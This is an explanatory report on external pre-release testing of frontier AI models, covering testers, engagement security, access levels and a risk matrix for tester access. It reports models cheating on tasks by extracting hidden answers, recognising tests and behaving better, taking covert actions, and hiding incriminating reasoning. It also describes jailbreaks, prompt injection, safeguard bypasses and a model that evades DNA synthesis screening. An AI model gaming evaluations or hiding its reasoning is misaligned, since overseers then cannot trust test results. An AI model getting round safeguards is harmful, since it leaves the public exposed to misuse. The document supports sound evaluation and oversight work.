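# Security terms for external evaluators and government testers of unreleased AI models

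## Who tests AI models before release, and how an engagement runs

In pre-release testing, people outside the company that built a new AI model examine it in the days or weeks before the public can use it. The testers may be a research organisation, a government institute or a single expert on contract. They try to learn what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. The developer considers their findings when deciding how to release the model, and often summarises them in the system card, the long safety document that accompanies a major release.

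The conflict between access and security shapes all pre-release testing. Testers who see too little of a model can miss a dangerous capability, but a developer who grants access carelessly can leak the model or let the wrong people use a version without its usual protections.

### A model and its versions

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, and the developer has no control over what they do. Companies that want to keep control therefore hold the weights on their own servers and let others use the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which a customer's program sends text and receives the model's output. This helps with security as well as sales, because controlling the API lets a company enforce its usage policies,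 as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has pointed out.

Developers save versions of a model during development, called checkpoints. Outside testers usually work on a checkpoint because the finished model may not exist yet. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. In 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that specialises in biological risks, had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) come from the checkpoint that OpenAI had described as representative of the launch, and from a less protected version of that checkpoint.

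Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs. A helpful-only model lacks these trained refusals and answers any request, however harmful. SecureBio also uses the term "railfree" for a helpful-only model with the filters turned off as well.

A company may give outside testers a more dangerous version of its model than the public will ever get, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused. The railfree variant set a new high score on the task and evaded a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, though by a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient. If SecureBio had tested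 only the launch candidate, it would not have learned that the model had this ability, and an attacker who got past the refusals might have discovered it first.

Testing a model's safeguards requires the opposite set-up, with all of them switched on. SecureBio ran such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Testers therefore ask for both set-ups. The wish list in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes a helpful-only version alongside the release version, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

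### Who the testers are

Evaluation organisations build their own tests and run them on successive models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

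Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. It gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether the model would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it had recognised an alignment test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only reassuring answers. A third organisation, Irregular, tests hacking skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not break into fully hardened targets.

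Government institutes do similar work and can draw on national security information that private groups lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built up its evaluation team since November 2023. When it tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew prohibited hacking content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI told the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), in a survey of developers' safety practices, that it had worked with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on testing the reasoning model o3. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated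 Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Contract red-teamers are individual experts whom a developer engages to attack or probe a model. OpenAI (2025) lists its Red Teaming Network of outside specialists separately from its work with METR and Apollo. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this "probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards. The distinction hardly matters for security, because both give a private individual access that the public does not have. Red-teamers work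 on a small scale, each spending about ten hours with a model by one rough estimate from 2024, whereas an evaluation organisation brings tests that took it about 10,000 hours to develop.

Researchers apply to the developer to join early-access programmes. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to the company's next models before release. OpenAI hoped they would develop new evaluations and improve its understanding of emerging risks.

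### Customers, bounty hunters and auditors

An ordinary customer gets the finished product with its safeguards on and doesn't have to report back to the developer. Customers are harder to distinguish from evaluators when a company sells a less guarded version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in biomedicine or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos. Mythos customers go through vetting much as evaluators do, but they want the model for their own work, and Anthropic has already decided to release it.

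A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward people who find and report flaws. In a public bounty, the developer does not choose the participants and need not give them anything that other users don't have.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has kept to a rule or a promise. An auditor might read the test records and interview staff without ever prompting the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of that industry body's member companies, excludes regulatory compliance from its account of outside testing. Compliance audits and outside testing are easy to confuse at present because six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor does not in itself give an outside tester access to an unreleased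 model. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

### From GPT-4 to late 2026

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. Little external testing followed for more than a year. In 2024, people who work on AI safety complained that developers praised external evaluation but hardly used it. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Google was a partial exception. It gave outside groups several weeks of access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

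METR's record supports the complaint. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluations between the March 2023 report and one on GPT-4o in August 2024, when GPT-4o had been public for about three months. Entries are more frequent after that, and the list now has fifteen. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement.

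In late 2026, outside testing around a major release is routine at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo, in addition to the work of METR and SecureBio. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 covers tests by METR and AISI, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outsiders still do the smaller part of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that few organisations could do such work rigorously and securely.

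### The course of an engagement

Engagements differ, but OpenAI's published terms and the accounts of its testers make it possible to follow one from beginning to end.

An engagement starts with an agreement, which includes a non-disclosure agreement that the tester signs. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information covers unreleased models, all their outputs, and the terms of the contract itself. The parties also agree on payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, but some decline; METR accepts free access and computing credit but no fee. For security, the parties decide at this stage what counts as confidential and who must keep it confidential.

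Next, the developer uses security checks to decide whether the tester's staff and systems are fit to hold what they will receive. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show this before they get any privileged access. AISI, for example, hires people to attack its own systems, keeps a named list for each group of staff, restricts information to those who need it, and uses code names for every company and every pre-release exercise.

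Then the developer issues credentials, typically API keys, and decides who gets them and which versions of the model they open. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a railfree version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer). It also got a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire on risk. OpenAI kept the weights, which matters for security because a company can cancel a stolen key but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. The next section covers what further access a tester might have and what it would reveal.

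Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a standard round of one or two weeks, and a deeper round of several weeks with full expert red-teaming if earlier results raise concerns. Because developers often leave little time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. Rushed or limited testing can understate a model's danger. When AISI raised the computing budget tenfold in one set of hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing.

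Two security decisions arise while the tests run. The first is where to run them, and how well that environment confines a model with hacking skills. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular let models reach the public internet during exercises that were meant to be sealed off. The second is who keeps the logs. Testers need to keep their questions out of training data, because later models could otherwise score well from memory. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed".

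The draft findings are themselves sensitive, because a full account of how testers removed a model's safeguards, or got it to help with a weapon, also serves as instructions for doing so. The tester must decide who may read the dangerous parts, and that does not always include the developer. AISI, for example, was still working out how to tell companies about findings that touch on national security.

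The developer then reviews the draft and has to distinguish confidential material from material it merely dislikes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on non-public information.

Publishing the results requires deciding how much technical detail to make public. SecureBio's public summary reports that the DNA screening method works but does not describe it. Timing is also tight. METR's post is dated 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its first group of trusted organisations.

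Finally, the developer closes the account. It must decide when the access keys stop working and what happens to the material the tester has collected, some of it from a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests. The contract excerpts from OpenAI treat an unreleased version's outputs as confidential until that version is released, so the outputs of a helpful-only version may stay confidential indefinitely. The excerpts have no clause on deleting transcripts, so under those terms the transcripts' security depends on how well the tester protects its files.

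## How deep a tester's access can go, and what each level reveals

The access that METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol covered the model's text but not the computations behind it. METR found it reassuring in one respect that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice something worse. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which in ordinary pre-release testing, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

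### Black, grey and white boxes

Much of the vocabulary for depth of access comes from two papers. In one of them, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They sorted this access into five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and collecting outputs), fine-tuning (training the model further), inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and getting background information such as training data. Evaluators at the time mostly studied behaviour, so basic sampling was enough for much of their work, but the researchers thought it might not be enough for later models.

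Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sampling a model's outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. They adapted three terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access is full access to the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an output) and the gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result.

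The main argument against relying on queries alone is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that none does. The tester's choice of prompts also biases the result. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

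In *Black box auditing is fine*, mathbabe (2024), who audits algorithms with black-box access for a living, disagreed with the paper and attributed its view to academics writing about work done mostly outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and defends it because it shows auditors how the system would behave in practice, works on any model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These are good reasons to start with sampling, especially when the tester wants to know how a system usually behaves, but they matter less when the tester is looking for something rare or something the model may be hiding.

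### Three dimensions and three levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from two other dimensions, information about the model and time. A tester with only a week can't make much use of a thick file of training documents, and even one who has every document will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) with only black-box access. More of one dimension can sometimes make up for a little less of another. Token probabilities, for instance, save time because they give steadier estimates from fewer samples.

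One taxonomy divides access into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; a switch for the safety classifiers | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities of output tokens; the classifiers' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible next token); fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that training minimises); full access to the classifiers |
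| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; the model specification; domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions | Model context protocols (set-up of its connections to tools and data); settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent, including how it filters outside sources |
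| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the test runs, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; accuracy and performance of the filters; design of filters, monitors and refusal logic | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including adversarial prompts; rules on staff access |
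| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 business days.

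The labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are less precise than the lists of operations they cover. AL1 counts as black-box access, yet it includes helpful-only versions and switches for the filters, which ordinary customers don't get. Its "minimal" information includes the design of the filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box unless the tester supplies the loss function. Charnock and colleagues also list viewing some activations under grey-box access but leave activations out of AL2. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" therefore tells the reader little, and would do better to list the operations.

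### What each operation can answer

Sampling shows what a model does with the inputs a tester tries, but it often misses rare behaviour. Suppose an AI agent that checks invoices approves an obviously fraudulent one once in 10,000 outputs. A tester who sends 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing nothing wrong.

The tester needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad approval. If 1,000 queries produce no bad approvals, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the actual rate in this example. At the actual rate, a company that put ten million fraudulent invoices through the agent would pay about 1,000 of them. These figures also hold only if the tester's invoices resemble the real ones. If only a certain phrase sets off the behaviour and the tester never thinks of it, even a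 million queries may not be enough.

Seeing only a model's outputs doesn't tell a tester why the model did something. When an agent fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill or it may be holding back. The raw chain of thought often shows which, because the model may write that it is declining or that it suspects a test. This evidence is useful only as long as the model keeps writing such things down. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

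Token probabilities show how likely a model was to produce an output that it didn't produce. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. A sampling algorithm then picks one token. Bucknall and Trager describe a method called scoring, in which the tester names a token and reads its probability at a given position. If the invoice agent has to answer "approve" or "reject", the tester can read the probability of "approve", say 0.0001, from a single query instead of sending 30,000. To get the probability of a fixed phrase of several tokens, the tester multiplies together each token's probability given the tokens before it.

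The shortcut fails in several common situations. Sabotage in a computer program can take countless forms, so a tester can't add up all their probabilities. An API that returns only the few likeliest tokens leaves out one with a probability of 0.0001. The tester still has to find the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to test this way, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning in that particular run. If every line of reasoning leaves the same 1-in-10,000 chance of "approve", one query is still enough. But if one line of reasoning in 10,000 makes approval certain and the rest rule it out, the tester has to sample that line to detect the possibility of approval, and needs 30,000 samples again.

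When a model refuses a request, its output probabilities mostly reflect the refusal. Testers can avoid this by using a helpful-only version, which has had its refusals removed, as in SecureBio's DNA test. But they depend on the developer to remove the refusals thoroughly, and a version that no longer refuses might still underperform on purpose.

With fine-tuning access, testers can remove a model's safety training themselves. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Testers can therefore measure how much capability an attacker could recover with a little extra training, which they can't do with a fixed helpful-only version. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or when the weights may become public. The results need careful interpretation,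 since a tester who trains the model on many worked solutions may be teaching it a skill instead of uncovering one.

Activations let a tester look for things that never appear in the text. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or pandering to a user's views. A black-box tester can compare a model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but might not find an example of pandering. A tester with activations can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so is unlikely to pander to them even on prompts that nobody has tried. Sampling rarely provides such evidence that a failure is absent, though it isn't proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Gradients, which come with the same level of access, help testers search for inputs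 that break the model, including apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

A pattern in the activations may accompany a behaviour without causing it. A tester can test for causation by steering the model, which means strengthening or suppressing the pattern while the model runs, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

A copy of the weights doesn't let a tester answer any question that white-box access through an interface can't. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when a tester can run any white-box operation through an interface but can't copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, this access allows fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks and the study of a model's internals. A copy would also free the tester from the developer's interface and query limits. An evaluator who says that a test needs white-box access is therefore not necessarily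 asking for the weights. The practical difficulty is building the interface. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described designing one that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once as an open research problem. Bucknall and Trager had proposed a more modest "research API" with logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, fine-tuning, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out.

### Evaluation awareness

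The main recent argument for giving testers access to more than a model's text is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a deceptive model could use this ability to pass its evaluations and behave differently after release. Apollo runs such evaluations, so it has an interest in getting more access, but it offers experimental evidence.

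Apollo Research reports that, in a project with OpenAI, researchers measured how often the reasoning model o3 took covert actions (misbehaviour it kept hidden) before and after they edited its reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so the two edits presumably began from different sets of runs.

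This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers edited the reasoning and the behaviour changed with it. An evaluator who tested o3 without the edit would still have seen it misbehave, but would have underestimated the rate by nearly half. The experiment required permission to rewrite a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there, but not access to activations or weights. Standard black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing, and AL1 to AL3 don't list it separately.

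Editing the reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. It ran automated audits in which another AI model or a second copy of Mythos Preview drew the model into risky scenarios, and discarded the audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the rest, it applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes a model's internal state in words, just before each reply. A language model then judged whether the description suggested that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested.

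Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, and a further 9.4% were ambiguous. Awareness appeared only in the internal state in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Apollo compares the 6.5% with the 0.8%, which slightly understates verbalised awareness, since it appeared in 1.1% of turns in total. Someone reading only the text would still have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. In one missed case, the model was playing a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. It wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the deal were real, while the verbaliser's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

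The share of turns also understates how common the awareness was. Anthropic found some unverbalised awareness in more than a quarter of conversations. It was much rarer in the company's real internal use of the model for coding, where only seven of about 2,700 turns showed it and the model never mentioned it in writing. Anthropic cautioned that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms.

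It is less clear whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked the most unverbalised awareness and the others. It also tried steering an early version of the model. The researchers recorded activations on matched pairs of prompts, for example one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction representing test awareness, then suppressed that direction during the audits. As a control, they repeated the procedure with directions unrelated to testing.

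Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo advises assuming that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 experiment supports that view more than the Mythos Preview experiments do, which suggest a real but modest effect. Anthropic's tools were also imperfect. A second method of detecting awareness, a probe built from prompts with and without phrases such as "this is a test", agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

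An outside evaluator with black-box access could not have run these tests or checked Anthropic's interpretation of the results. Apollo therefore asks for access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. If a developer has built a tool to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool.

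### What testers receive

Such work takes time as well as access. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the test periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. These are the ones for models from 2025 and 2026 from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Tester | Time | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
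| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Access from 7 days before launch | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | System card |
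| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

The figures are rough, since OpenAI and METR give different lengths for the same work on o3 and many developers disclose nothing. Still, none of these test periods lasted the 20 business days (four weeks) that all three access levels require. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, although its staff describe a standard round as one or two weeks.

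Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. But Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing periods can delay a release, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

Other companies have reported longer tests. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind reported that its longest period of continuous outside access to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they managed to do in that time. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*,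 although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5.

The access that companies disclose mostly goes no deeper than the model access of AL1. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access they had given was to a helpful-only or base model with no filters. Google DeepMind's deepest was black-box access with the filters off. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside researchers versions with reduced refusals and turned off content filtering for the biology and chemistry tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

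The number of queries a tester may send also varies. Z.ai set no limit. Google DeepMind and xAI gave testers higher quotas than customers, but a tight quota could still prevent a tester from running the 30,000 queries in the invoice example.

Government testers have had somewhat deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as the classifiers' scores and design, which covers part of AL2. Evidence for the rest of AL2 is older. Charnock and colleagues' examples of developers offering fine-tuning, sampling controls or token probabilities date from 2022 and 2023. For AL3, they reported in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model.

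## What each level of access exposes to theft, leaks and misuse

Developers hold back deeper access partly because they fear losing control of their models. Whether that fear is justified depends on what each kind of access would let someone steal, leak or misuse. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on this in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks drawn from the discussions and rates them for each kind of access in a matrix.

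### The seven risks

In model theft, an adversary obtains a working copy of the model. The adversary may copy the weights or train another model on the first one's outputs (distillation). In capability reconstruction, the adversary learns enough about how the developer made the model (its training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques) to make something similar. As an example of reconstruction, Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors indicted for stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models.

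A thief who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model at once, whereas someone who has learned the method still needs data, chips and a training run. Distillation falls between the two, because the distiller also has to train a model and ends up with an imitation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes stealing for accuracy, where the copy has to match the original only on certain tasks, from stealing for fidelity, where it has to behave identically on every input. Distillation can achieve the first, but a thief who wants an exact copy of a large language model needs the weights. Hurel and colleagues don't keep their categories fully separate. They cite the Carlini paper, in which researchers recovered one layer of a model through its API, under reconstruction in their definitions but under theft in their matrix.

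In model manipulation, an adversary changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data, inserting a backdoor or removing its safety controls. Jailbreaks and prompt injection leave the model unchanged, and Hurel and colleagues put both in one category, safety bypass. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. In 2025, security researchers found that a single such email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data.

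A jailbreak's effect ends with the session, but manipulating the model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. How far the damage spreads depends on which copy the adversary can change. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy, a backdoor in it won't reach the public unless the developer releases that copy or builds on it.

The remaining risks are familiar from ordinary computer security. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary, when a mistake or inadequate protections let sensitive material out. In credential compromise, an outsider obtains a tester's password, key or access token. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. In access persistence, a tester's access still works after the authorised period and an adversary exploits it.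 These last two risks can easily combine, because a forgotten key is still useful to an attacker and nobody is monitoring it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as an outcome of the other risks. It can also follow from legitimate access. Their example is a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to automate break-ins, potentially at 17 or more organisations.

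### The Access–Risk Matrix

Each row of the matrix is a kind of access, and most correspond to operations described in the previous section. "Configuration" covers system prompts and settings, "environment and scaffolding" covers the tools, networks and credentials connected to the model, and "compute" covers the servers that run it.

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. Hurel and colleagues call these severity levels, but by their definitions the ratings measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

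| Access (levels) | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (AL1–2) | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals (AL2–3) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals (AL2–3) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
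| Configuration (AL1–2) | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data (AL2–3) | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results (AL1–2) | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding (AL1–2) | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Compute (AL2–3) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

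A dash means "not applicable". Each rating comes with a short list of reasons, and the high rating for safety bypass through queries has three. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to be safe (competing objectives). A request can take a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered (mismatched generalisation). Attackers can also exploit patterns in what the model refuses. Any paying customer can use all three methods, so a tester with ordinary queries adds little to this risk once the model is on sale.

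The matrix lists a high theft risk for anyone who can read a model's internals, because they might copy the weights. But that row also covers reading activations. A tester who can study activations through an interface but can't download the weights poses less of this risk. A developer who used the matrix to refuse all white-box access would be treating both kinds of access as equally risky.

Training data and reconstruction are also rated high because methods, pipelines and alignment techniques amount to a blueprint. The rating for compute and access persistence is based on infrastructure access being the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

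Hurel and colleagues conclude from the matrix that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, with four high ratings, because an adversary can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. No kind of access is free of risk. Even plain queries allow some distillation, and an attacker can use low-risk access for reconnaissance before a more serious attack. They also conclude that stolen or lingering credentials make every other threat worse, so developers need to manage and revoke credentials whatever the test.

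The table supports the first lesson well and the last one less well. It marks access persistence as not applicable to reading a model's internals, though a forgotten account that can read weights seems like a serious problem. It also marks credential compromise as not applicable to environment access, which includes authentication tokens, though an earlier table in the paper lists credential compromise as a risk of that access. Hurel and colleagues say queries and evaluation data are the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, but each has a high rating in the table, while configuration has no high ratings.

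### How much evidence supports the ratings

The ratings are expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, in workshops and individually, and the drafts' later reviewers included workshop participants. They also drew on research and reported incidents, but only 16 of the 47 ratings in the matrix have a citation, and none of those are for credential compromise or access persistence. The matrix therefore offers no evidence of how often AI evaluators lose data through stolen passwords, though the ratings may still be right, since this happens to companies in every industry.

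Most of the incidents in the paper don't involve evaluators. Its example of manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, whose maker fine-tuned an openly available model and didn't need anyone's permission. Its example of access persistence is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of training guidance open to the public. This looks more like accidental exposure, and nobody has reported malicious use of the contents. The clearest case of a leak that began with access for outside researchers is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model.

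Hurel and colleagues concede much of this. They call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive", and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples are not necessarily specific to evaluation. They blame part of the problem on how few incidents companies disclose, and suggest correcting the matrix as data from real engagements accumulates.

The paper is also narrower in scope than its title suggests. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government testers, who have had some of the deepest access. It focuses on what people do with access and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself, so it is little help in judging the risk that a model will break out of a test.

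The paper's thin evidence is a better reason for caution than Google's support for the project. A developer might benefit from a paper that makes outside access look dangerous, but this one argues for more access under better controls, and evaluators took part in the workshops.

### What output probabilities give away

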